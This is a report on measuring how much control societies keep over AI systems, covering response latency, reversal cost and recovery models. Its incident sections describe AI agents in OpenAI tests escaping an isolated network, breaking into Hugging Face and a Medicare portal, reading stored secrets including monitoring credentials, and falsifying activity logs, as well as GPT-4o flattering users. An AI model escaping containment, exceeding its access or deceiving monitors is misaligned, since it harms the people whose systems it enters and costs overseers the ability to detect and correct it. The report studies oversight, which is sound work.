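# Measuring how much control a society keeps over AI: time, cost, reversibility, breadth and contestability

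## What it means to have more or less control over AI

Collective control over AI is the ability of a society, through its people and institutions, to halt, correct or steer the AI systems that affect it. A society can have more or less of this control, although public debate tends to treat it as something humanity either has or has lost. In other fields, people measure degrees of control by how long a reactor takes to shut down, what a product recall costs or how many votes it takes to block a law. Similar measurements are possible for AI, though no index of them is generally accepted.

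Suppose two societies each rely on an AI system to pay pensions and sickness benefits. The first kept its old software and enough trained staff to run it, so it can switch the AI system off within an hour, and payments would be slow for a few days. The second let its old software lapse and dismissed the staff. It can also switch the system off, but building a replacement would take a year and a ruinous sum, and millions of people would go unpaid if it stopped the system sooner. Both governments can truthfully say that they are able to turn the system off. Calling both "in control" leaves out how long a replacement would take, how much it would cost, and whether people would still be paid in the meantime.

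Recent definitions of losing control have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition combines cost and reversibility into a single judgment and sets no threshold for "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same wording and bases its whole classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control by whether there is a clear path to regaining it, and includes control that people cede passively as well as control that AI systems undermine. The second society has not lost control under any of these definitions, because its system still obeys and it has a path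 back, though one that would take a year. Yet it is in a far worse position than the first, a difference that the terms "control" and "loss of control" alone cannot describe. Some writers have begun to add grades, as in the taxonomy of Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*.

### Two definitions of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most writing on loss of control never says what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to choose goals that are attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls a journey faster than light, because it is unattainable, and someone who plays the lottery honestly does not control whether they win, because they cannot win reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise either,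 because the sun would come up anyway.

Chin and colleagues treat control as getting what one wants, whether or not one commands any particular thing. In their example, a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. People can therefore lose control because of AI without any AI system gaining it, as when a court is so flooded with AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer do its job. This report uses a narrower sense of collective control, which covers only the goals of making a given AI system stop, stop making a given error, or serve a different purpose. This leaves out some of what Chin and colleagues care about, but it makes measurement feasible.

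Under this definition, control also comes in degrees and is always relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company controls which parcels go where, while the driver controls the truck. When Air Canada's chatbot promised discounts against company policy, the airline lost control of some of its customer service but kept control of its aircraft. The definition doesn't set a threshold for "reliably", which means whatever the people setting the goal decide it means. That might be 95% uptime for a computer system, but governments often have no standard that definite. Anyone who wants a number has to choose a standard first and state it.

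*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a second definition, in which control is the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while doing so can still change the outcome. The paper separates technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Institutional control depends on technical control, which guarantees nothing by itself.

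The first of the two societies shows why the separation matters. Suppose its engineers can still shut down the benefits system within an hour of being told to, but a new law allows only a minister to order it, and the minister receives error reports once a quarter. Responding to an error would then take months instead of an hour, even though the system itself has not changed.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also include in their definition accountability for people who fail to use the capacity when they should. This is an odd part of a definition of an ability, since a ruler who answers to nobody may still be able to stop a machine. Accountability makes more sense as evidence for forecasting what would happen in a crisis, because an official who would be punished for failing to order a shutdown is more likely to order one than an official who would be punished for doing so.

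Both definitions leave open what the people in control do to the system, which is mostly to halt, correct or steer it. Halting an AI system means making it stop acting, for a time or for good. Correcting it means removing a particular error from its behaviour and, where possible, repairing what the error did. Steering it means changing the purpose it serves or the direction in which it develops, even when nothing has gone wrong. A society may be good at one of these and bad at another. The second society above could probably correct a miscalculated pension in an afternoon, but it cannot halt the system for a week.

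### Collingridge's easily corrected decision

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, wrote *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, when his main worries were things like nuclear power and leaded petrol. He started from ignorance: nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, so mistakes are certain, and the sensible course is to prefer decisions that are easy to put right. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition. A decision is easy to correct, or highly corrigible, when two things hold. If it is a mistake, people can discover this quickly and cheaply; and the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can eliminate quickly and at little expense. (AI researchers use "corrigible" for something else, a system that does not resist correction. Collingridge meant the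 decision.)

Few technologies meet the definition for long, and Collingridge's dilemma of control explains why. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control is "costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed how people built and used cars, but there was no way to predict the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. Decades later, when the harms were obvious, those changes were hard to make.

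In between, the technology becomes entrenched as other technologies grow up around it, so that changing it means changing them as well. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, a technology's effects become visible only as it spreads and becomes embedded in economic life, which also makes it hard to change. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs Collingridge identified for technologies that are especially hard to change, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Large, rigid systems can be cheap to run once they exist, but if the decision to build them turns out to be wrong, society is slow to respond and the remedies are expensive.

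Most of the measures one would want for AI are already in the definition of an easily corrected decision, or in the two formulations Collingridge considered equivalent to it: choosing systems that are easy to control, and keeping future options open.

| In Collingridge's account | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| People discover the mistake quickly and remove its costs quickly | Latency | The time from the start of a problem to the moment an intervention has verifiably taken effect |
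| They remove the costs of the mistake at little expense | Reversal cost | The least cost of restoring a specified earlier condition, or one as good, within a stated period |
| Applying a remedy is cheap | Intervention cost | What those who intervene, and those who depend on the system, give up when it stops or changes |
| Future options stay open | Recoverable states | The situations from which some available course of action still leads back to the condition people want to keep |

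The word "quickly" in the definition needs a point of comparison. The natural one is the window for action, the time from the start of a problem to the last moment when intervening would still prevent the harm. The control margin is this window minus the latency, and a society has control over that harm only while the margin is positive.

If the benefits system began to underpay some claimants, both societies might notice at once, with 90 days before claimants started losing their homes. The first society needs an hour to intervene, so its margin would be 90 days less an hour. The second needs a year, so its margin would be minus 275 days, and it would have no control over this harm, whether or not it had an off switch. If a harm instead took ten years to become irreversible, both societies would have a positive margin and would differ in how much it cost them to intervene.

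The three formulations are probably not equivalent. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as distinguishing the ease of correcting a specific error from the wider society's ability to change a technology's direction effectively, cheaply and in time. This distinction is worth keeping for AI, because a company might fix every reported fault in a hiring model within a day while nobody outside the company has any say in whether employers should use such models.

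That example also suggests that the definition leaves out breadth, which is how many independent actors, or combinations of actors, can bring about an intervention. In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge pictures a single controller who monitors a system's behavior and steers it by adjusting its variables. With only one controller, the question of how many people could step in doesn't arise. A state in which a single ministry corrects every error overnight would score perfectly on his definition until someone captured the ministry.

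Collingridge's 1980 definition also leaves out the people affected by decisions. An average correction time doesn't show whether a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses can challenge the refusal and win. Contestable share is the proportion of AI-made or AI-shaped decisions that an affected party can challenge with a real chance of changing them. Genus and Stirling observe that Collingridge never says how to determine who counts as affected, or how such people would gain influence over those with more power. Still, they read his whole project as an attempt to give excluded people more say over technology, and in 1992 he wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, each with a veto.

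### What any figure must specify

Suppose a government announces that its control over the benefits system is "one hour". Nobody can check this figure or compare it with another country's until the government specifies who intervenes, on what system, how, against which problem, and over what period.

The answer can depend heavily on who wants to change the system, what change they want, what failure they are responding to and what period the measurement covers. The ministry's engineers may need an hour for a change that takes a claimants' association two years, because the association has to go through the courts. Switching the system off may be much faster than retraining it. A failure that stops all payments shows up the same morning, while a slight bias against one group of claimants may go unnoticed for years, all of which count towards latency. The figure may also be out of date in three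 years, if the last people who can run the old software have retired by then.

People most easily forget to specify the boundary of the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe the same line as a machine plus a person who checks its output, or as a single system that includes the person. The choice affects any count of interventions. If a clerk reviewing an AI's payments rejects a bad one, that is an intervention under the first description but normal operation under the second. For AI, the boundary also depends on which copies of the model are included, because stopping one installation is different from stopping all of them.

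Chin and colleagues insist that control is relative to "who" and "at what level". The list includes "who" directly and covers "at what level" through the choice of system and problem. A figure that specifies all five items can still be wrong, but someone can show that it is wrong.

### An ability, and how to estimate one

A society can have control over AI without using it. Manheim and Homewood define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition they take from the literature on company boards. A country that has never halted an AI system might be excellent at doing so or completely unable to, and its record would look the same in either case.

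Chin and colleagues define control as an ability, but they also call being in control an active state, one that requires someone or something to be performing actions. The two are consistent if watching counts as acting. A society that monitors its benefits system, and would step in if payments went wrong, is then acting even in a year when it never steps in. If it monitored nothing and payments went right by luck, it would not be in control of them, just as humanity is not in control of the sunrise.

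Measuring control means estimating what would happen if a particular problem arose. To stop the problem in time, somebody has to notice it, somebody with authority has to order a shutdown, and the shutdown has to work. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of noticing faulty payments in time is 90%, the chance of a timely order once someone has noticed is 50%, and the chance that the shutdown then works in time is 95%. The chance of stopping the payments in time is the product of these, about 43%. An engineer who tested only the switch would report 95%, which is accurate for technical control but leaves out whether anyone would notice the problem and order the shutdown in time.

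Such probabilities would come partly from real episodes and partly from drills. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that claims a power to stop an AI system to show that someone has exercised it or tested it under independent observation, or else to admit that neither has happened. Without such evidence, they write, the power is "a claim, not a fact". They also insist that a count of stops is not a score, because frequent stops may reflect either vigilant supervisors or weak control earlier on. They prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. That measure seems better, though it is still somewhat ambiguous, because an organisation that decides well the first time will have few changes to report.

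The collapse of Credit Suisse shows how hard it can be to estimate control, even with a long record to go on. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over the bank, used many of them, and expressed concern about it for years. It never used the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. An assessment made a year earlier from FINMA's legal powers would have rated its control as high. FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit also needed strengthening, which suggests that it lacked some of the powers it needed. It may have had the others all along but been unwilling to use them, and an outsider could not have worked out how much each problem mattered by counting its past interventions.

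## How long it takes to halt or redirect an AI system

Time is probably the easiest part of control to measure, because incidents leave dated records. It is also easy to measure badly. The engineers who can switch off a benefits system within an hour are timing only the end of a response that should have begun when the payments first went wrong. Latency runs from that moment until an intervention has verifiably taken effect, and it has five stages:

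- Detection lasts from the start of the problem until a person or an automatic monitor notices that something is wrong.
- Attribution lasts until people know which system is responsible and roughly what it is doing.
- Decision lasts until someone with the authority to intervene orders it, including the time it takes to tell that person.
- Execution lasts until staff have carried out the order.
- Verification lasts until someone has checked that the intervention worked.

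Similar divisions already exist. Chin and colleagues describe a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which can fail because indicators lag behind events, decision-makers freeze or actions come at the wrong time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides the response to an AI emergency into detection, escalation and containment. Neither treats attribution or verification as a separate stage, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that both should be.

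The stages don't have to come in this order. If staff stop a system first and investigate afterwards, the time to halt it no longer includes attribution, but they will sometimes stop a system that was not at fault.

### The window for action

A latency of six hours would be excellent for a system that miscalculates pensions but useless for one that trades shares. Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants have long calculated the process safety time, which is the period between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the moment by which protective action must be complete to prevent it. If the cooling fails in a reactor vessel, and the vessel will burst unless a relief valve is open within eight minutes, the process safety time is eight minutes. The combined response time of the sensor, the logic that processes its signal and the valve must fit within that period,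 so a valve that opens in one second doesn't help if the sensor takes nine minutes to register the heat. Engineers often aim to use no more than half the available time, since they may have misjudged either that time or the equipment's response time.

The window for action applies the same idea to a society and an AI system, and arms controllers make a related comparison when they estimate a nuclear programme's breakout time. Written out in full:

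control margin = window for action − (detection + attribution + decision + execution + verification)

The analogy is limited because physics and chemistry largely determine how long a vessel takes to burst, and the vessel does nothing to bypass the valve. People have much weaker evidence for estimating how long they have to intervene in an AI system, and the system's own behaviour may shorten that time.

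Suppose a national AI system that orders medicines for hospitals starts ordering too little of one antibiotic. No hospital will run out if staff place and confirm a correct order within 72 hours. Pharmacists notice the shortfall after 40 hours. It takes another 20 hours to rule out the warehouse and the supplier and trace the problem to the AI system. The official who can override the system takes 12 hours to approve doing so, staff need 6 hours to switch to manual ordering, and confirming the new orders takes 2 more. The latency is 40 + 20 + 12 + 6 + 2 = 80 hours, so the margin is 72 − 80 = −8 hours.

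If the ministry bought an off switch that made the change to manual ordering instantly, the latency would fall to 74 hours, which is still 2 hours too long, although this improvement would be easier to demonstrate than the others considered here. Adding instant confirmation would bring the latency to exactly 72 hours, leaving no margin. Halving the detection time instead would bring it down to 60 hours, leaving a margin of 12. Letting the pharmacist on duty override the system without waiting for approval would also work, saving 12 hours and leaving a margin of 4.

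Verification is counted because an intervention can fail, and people who have not checked will then believe that they have stopped a system that is still running. When an intervention works the first time, there is a fair case for leaving verification out, since the corrected orders in this example take effect after 78 hours whether or not anyone confirms them.

### Three incidents, stage by stage

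In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model and of GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents, which are models working through long tasks with software tools, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material to help them solve the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and copied private source code at 00:50 on 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own network at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. They found the link to Hugging Face the next day.

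The window for protecting the source code was therefore about 44 hours, but OpenAI took 205 hours to begin stopping the agents, a margin of about minus 161 hours. Detection took 199 of the 205 hours, so even an instant stop at the alert would have been about 155 hours too late.

The choice of start date changes the window and the latency but not the margin, which is the deadline minus the time when the intervention takes effect. OpenAI's account of the attack itself begins on 8 July, when agents got around the network controls and onto the internet. Counting from then, the window is about 121 hours and the latency about 282, so the margin is still minus 161 hours.

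The start date affects which stage looks slowest. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity crashed a software service, which OpenAI took offline and rebuilt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. Counted from late May, detection was quick, and most of the roughly 54 days before the first stops on 19 July were spent working out what people had seen and deciding what to do.

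May is a debatable starting point. Some agents used Hugging Face accounts without permission that month, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But OpenAI also acknowledges in its report that the unreleased model had trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. That link seems strong enough to count the May sightings as missed warnings, though perhaps not as the start of the attack.

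There was also no agreed standard for the decision on 27 June. Somani and colleagues had warned the year before that the industry had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI has since said it is developing triggers based on severity.

Verification went wrong twice. After the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, which would have suggested to anyone checking that the rebuild had worked, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the unreleased family of models, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version that was still in use.

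The Australian case was slower and much less serious. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC). OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August and emailed a public inbox at Services Australia on 10 September. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. The agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

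By then there was no agent left to stop. OpenAI reported no evidence of continuing access, so the remaining task was to close the security hole before someone else used it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the access only through a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, and that the government described the impact as relatively minor. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

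In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said at the time that it completed the release on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and that the restoration took about a day.

| Stage | Hugging Face, 2026 (UTC) | Medicare portal, 2026 (Australian time) | GPT-4o, 2025 |
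|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 June, about 4–5am | 25 April |
| Detection | 19 July, 12:03, after 8 days 7 hours | By 12 August, after up to 54 days | By 27 April, after about 2 days |
| Attribution | To the tests on 19 July; to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July | To an OpenAI agent, in the same review | Almost immediate, since OpenAI had just released the update |
| Decision | Within 5½ hours of the alert, including attribution to the tests | 15 September, after about 34 days, 29 of them before OpenAI's email | 28 April, after about a day |
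| Execution | First stops 19 July, 17:37; new tests blocked by 20 July | Portal offline 15 September, 6pm | About a day |
| Verification | Shutdown of the model family reported by 23 July, but incomplete until 29 July | Staff still checking logs on 18 September | No separate date |
| Total before verification | 8½ days to the first stops | About 88½ days | About 4 days |
| Source | OpenAI | Information Age | OpenAI's account at the time |

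Measured from the first harm, detection was the longest stage in all three cases. It was shortest for GPT-4o, probably because millions of people were using the model and many complained. The agents in OpenAI's tests and the obscure statistics portal did not have large numbers of users who could notice problems and report them.

This limits what reporting deadlines can do. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The published review set neither a rule nor a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). If companies had to report within three days of discovering an incident, the total in the Medicare case would have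 fallen from about 89 days to 63, but the 54 days before OpenAI documented the access would have remained.

OpenAI's own changes target earlier stages. It wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, even before they have fully attributed the activity. This would take about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the team had then taken the same five and a half hours, it would have stopped them in time. However, this is OpenAI's judgment of its own system in hindsight, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

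### Why the average misleads

The share of incidents with a positive margin, meaning those resolved before the window closes, can be a better measure of control than the average time taken. Suppose two ministries each handle ten incidents, each with a window of 72 hours. The first takes 20 hours on nine of them and 500 on the other, for an average of 68. The second takes 70 hours every time. Its average is slightly worse, but it resolves 100% of its incidents within the window, compared with 90% for the first. If the missed incident is the one that does lasting damage, the second ministry has more of the control that matters.

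Slow cases are also likely to be worse than fast ones, because an unnoticed problem keeps doing harm. Whatever makes a problem hard to notice often makes it hard to trace too, so delays in one stage tend to come with delays in the next. An AI system can also cause delays itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's tests falsified their own activity logs, which slows detection if the people watching rely on those logs.

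The record has the least data on the slowest responses. Three incidents are too few to estimate how long the slowest one in a hundred would take, and the very slowest are missing because nobody has discovered those problems yet. The Medicare access would probably still be undiscovered if the Hugging Face attack had not led OpenAI to search billions of past agent runs. Published latencies are therefore likely to be too short as a group, and a company that looks harder for old incidents may appear to be getting slower.

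Drills and other tests of stop procedures can provide some of this data, mainly on how long decision and execution take. They are less useful for measuring detection time, since people who know a drill is coming are already looking for a problem.

### A constant latency in a faster world

A society that responds to AI problems as fast as it did five years ago may still have lost control, because the time it has to respond may have shrunk. If the hospitals in the earlier ordering-system example held half as much stock, the window might shrink from 72 hours to 36. The improved latency of 60 hours, which left 12 hours to spare, would then be 24 hours too long.

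Something like this may be happening in computer security. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The figures come from a minister by way of a news aggregator, so the direction of the change deserves more weight than the exact numbers. Services Australia took the portal offline about 135 hours after OpenAI's email arrived. That delay would hardly have mattered if exploitation took two and a half years, but it would be about 125 hours too long if exploitation took 10 hours.

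Agents can also do a lot during even a short delay. In the five and a half hours between the 19 July alert and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored keys, in OpenAI's systems. These included credentials for its security monitoring tool, which an attacker might be able to use to interfere with detection. If agents work twice as fast next year, responders will have to stop them in half the time to limit them to the same number of actions.

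The speed of development matters as well as the speed of action, because a new model can inherit a problem that nobody has yet found in the old one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two measurements for each new generation of frontier systems. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that someone else defined in advance. The review covers the system's new abilities, the tasks that people should stop trusting it to do, and any behaviour that the team still cannot explain. They avoid calling this "time to understand" because a team can finish a defined review but may never finish understanding the system.

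In a hypothetical case, a company builds a new generation of an AI system every six months, and one team takes four months to check each, finishing two months before the next is ready. If the company then starts building one every three months, and each check still takes four, the team falls another month behind with every generation. It finishes checking the twelfth generation built at the faster pace 15 months after that system was ready, by which time the company has built five more.

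A second review team would prevent the backlog. The two teams could take alternate generations, although each review would still end a month after the next generation was ready. This supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' view that the comparison is a warning indicator and that nothing special happens when the two clocks are equal. They are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last. They want each company to publish, in advance, a rule for what must be complete before the next major step. Companies would have to pause development until they met that rule, and would use the clocks to gauge the pressure on reviewers.

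A company can easily manipulate both the building time and the review time. It can start counting building time late, or define the review so narrowly that it ends early. The proposal would therefore have an independent supervisor measure both times, record the building time in stages and publish any change in how it counts them. Even accurate times don't measure the quality of a review, since a review can take longer and still miss more.

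In the Hugging Face case, about two months passed between the first signs in May and the recognition of their significance in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to illustrate the kind of delay they want companies to record, but they do not derive a general ratio from it. Such a ratio may still be more useful than their caution suggests, because it can reveal a loss of control before any incident happens, which latency measured from incidents cannot do.

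### Redirecting a system, and harms without a starting date

Redirecting an AI system usually takes longer than halting it. OpenAI began stopping the July tests within hours of the alert. Its plan to change how its models behave involves new training data, rewards and audits, and parts of it were still under way when OpenAI published its report in late August. In Australia, staff took the Medicare portal offline on the day they confirmed the vulnerability. The responsible minister then asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform, which takes longer. Changing the rules for AI companies takes longer still. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, at least six months after the agent got into the portal.

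Restoring GPT-4o took only about a day because OpenAI wanted to return to a version it still had. When no earlier version will do, someone has to build the new behaviour and then check it, and checking can take most of the time. Staff can usually see within minutes whether a system has stopped, unless there are forgotten copies like the one OpenAI found on 29 July. Showing that a system no longer makes a rare mistake requires many more observations. To be 95% confident that an error now occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, staff need to see about 3,000 independent cases in a row without it, which takes a month at 100 cases a day.

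A single latency figure for "intervening" would hide the large difference between the time it takes to halt a system and the time it takes to redirect it. It is better to report both, and to ask whether people can keep the system halted while they redirect it. If they can, they have to halt it in time to prevent the original harm, but they only have to finish redirecting it before they can no longer do without it. A society that cannot manage for a week without its benefits system has to correct it while it is running, and the errors continue in the meantime.

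Slow harms are harder to fit into the measure because they may have no clear start date, as when a hiring model gradually steers employers away from older applicants. The control margin can still be calculated if there is a deadline, because the start date cancels out. For example, a government that relies on AI for its benefits payments may not know when its dependence became a problem, but it can find out when the last people able to run the old software will retire. If that is three years away and training replacements takes two, the margin is one year.

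Some harms build up gradually, with no deadline after which it is too late to prevent them. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions that rely on AI, may be one of these. For such harms, it makes more sense to multiply the latency by the rate of damage. If a biased system wrongly refuses five claimants a week, and the problem takes two years to notice and correct, the system will have refused about 520 people. Responding twice as fast would have spared half of them, even though the control margin would never have changed from positive to negative.

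## How far a deployment can be reversed

When a ministry corrects a biased benefits system, the system stops refusing people it should pay, but the correction doesn't help the 520 or so claimants the system had already refused. The ministry can pay most of them what they were owed, with interest. Some will have lost their homes in the meantime. The ministry probably can't get those homes back, but it could offer these people other homes.

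People use "reversing" a deployment to mean any of three things, and their costs can be very different. Stopping the system prevents further effects. Restoring the earlier condition also requires removing the effects the system has already had. Where that is impossible, people may still be able to reach a different condition that is just as good.

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, compared nuclear power in India, France and the United States. He concluded that a technology is reversible to the extent that a society can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable material, institutional and symbolic outcomes. A country that closes its last reactor still has to look after waste that stays hazardous for thousands of years.

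A system can be made as good as it was before without being returned to exactly the same state. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents read the company's stored keys, and nobody can undo that. But the usual remedy for an exposed key is to replace it, and a system with new keys is as secure as it was before, provided nobody used the old ones first.

Other substitutes are more debatable. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. Whether a substitute will do depends on how much people value having the identical thing back and how much they value what it did. An AI system from another supplier can replace one that failed if all that matters about a pensions office is correct payments, but not if claimants also value talking to an official who understands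 their case. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that grows back after farming and may look just like the original but have different ecological features.

People may also accept a worse situation and judge it as good as the one they lost. *A generic metric of resilience from resistance to transformation* (Doyen and Béné, 2018) lists five responses to a shock, including "adaptive preference", in which people lower their expectations to cope. An example is a family that moves to a poorer and less safe neighbourhood after the father loses his job. Doyen and Béné count this as a form of resilience, which is consistent with their mathematics because a lower standard is easier to meet. But if reversibility were measured this way, a society could make almost any deployment "reversible" by getting used to the results. A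 measure of control should therefore use a standard that people set before the deployment, even though they may later have good reasons to change it.

Environmental researchers have the same difficulty. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found that these terms can express value judgments as well as describe changes.

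### The cheapest way back

The definition of reversal cost translates into a formula:

reversal cost = the smallest C(a), among all available courses of action a that restore the earlier condition, or one as good, by the deadline

Here C(a) is the cost of the course of action a. If no course of action works in time, the reversal cost is infinite.

Suppose an AI benefits system fails, and the ministry has three ways to get correct payments going again. It can rehire its former staff and revive the old software for $300 million in 9 months, adapt another supplier's AI system for $200 million in 11 months, or build a new one for $120 million in 18 months. If the deadline is two years, the reversal cost is $120 million. If it is one year, the cost is $200 million, or $300 million if the public doesn't accept another AI system as equal to human staff. If it is six months, the cost is infinite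 because no option can be completed in time.

Reversal cost is a minimum, so a successful demonstration gives only an upper limit. If a ministry has gone back to its old software for $300 million, the cost is at most $300 million, and somebody may yet find a cheaper way. Infinite cost is harder to establish because it requires an argument that no route exists, and a new technique could prove that argument wrong. An estimate based on an untried plan may be too low, as it would be if the $120 million replacement turned out not to work.

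Whether a change can be reversed can depend even more on the deadline than on the technique. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, lakes that fertiliser has made murky and full of algae may stay that way for a thousand years unless people change how they manage the surrounding soil. The damage is reversible over two thousand years, but within the lifetime of anyone alive today it is reversible only if farming changes.

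### Martin's model of recovery

Lakes also provide one of the clearest mathematical treatments of reversal cost. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, wanted to turn resilience from a metaphor into something people could calculate. Her method has five steps:

1. Describe the state of the system, x, the actions available to whoever manages it, u, and how the state changes as a result, dx/dt = f(x, u). For a lake, the state is the amount of phosphorus in the water and the amount flowing in each year. Managers can change the inflow, but only gradually.
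2. Define the wanted condition as a set of states, K. Martin's K contains every state in which the water is clear and the surrounding farms are profitable.
3. Find the states in K from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K for the whole period of interest. Mathematicians call this set the viability kernel.
4. For every state, calculate c(x), the cost of the best course of action from there. It is zero inside the kernel, finite if the system leaves K but can return by the end of the period, and infinite if it can't return by then.
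5. List the states to which an expected disturbance could push the system, and find the one with the highest cost. Resilience is the inverse of that cost.

As a formula, where D(x) is the set of states that a disturbance could cause from x:

resilience of x = 1 / (the largest c(y) for any y in D(x))

The recoverable states are those whose cost is zero or finite.

Step 3 identifies systems that look fine but cannot stay that way. Suppose people want a benefits office to make correct payments and to have enough trained staff to make them without AI. The office may meet both requirements today. But if all those staff retire next year and training replacements takes two years, the office is already outside the kernel, even though an inspector who checked only its present condition would find nothing wrong.

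Step 5 makes resilience depend on the worst case. If the office would miss two months of payments after its AI supplier went bankrupt and ten months after a cyberattack, its resilience is 1/10 per month, and preparing better for bankruptcy wouldn't improve it. If an expected disturbance would make recovery impossible, resilience is zero, however well the office would cope with the others. This caution is sensible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which disturbances to expect, because leaving one out can raise the score from zero to a respectable level.

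Doyen and Béné avoid the list of disturbances by measuring the largest shock a system can take and still remain within its limits in the long run. But their measure gives the same score to two offices that fail after a shock of the same size, even if one recovers in a day and the other in ten years. Martin's measure is better for reversal because it includes what happens after a failure.

### Three lakes

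Martin applies the method to a simple model of phosphorus in a lake. With her parameter values, the equation is:

dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

P is the phosphorus in the water, L is the inflow from human activity, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. The last term is phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. It is tiny while the water is clean but rises steeply as P approaches 1, which helps keep a dirty lake dirty.

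Martin compares lakes with three values of b. When b = 2, the lake loses phosphorus quickly and is reversible, meaning that the water clears if farmers cut the inflow.

In the equation with b = 0.8, the lake stays clear until the inflow passes about 0.51, then turns murky. Cutting the inflow back to 0.5 doesn't help, because the sediment now supplies enough phosphorus to keep the water murky. The inflow has to fall below about 0.14, a cut of more than 70%, before the lake clears. At an inflow of 0.3, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on which it was before. Scientists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

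When b = 0.4, the lake tips at an inflow of about 0.23 and would recover only if the inflow fell below about −0.38. Since the inflow can't be negative, cutting it can't restore the lake, and Martin calls this lake irreversible. That label depends on which actions are available. If managers could also remove phosphorus from the lake, it might be able to recover from the murky state.

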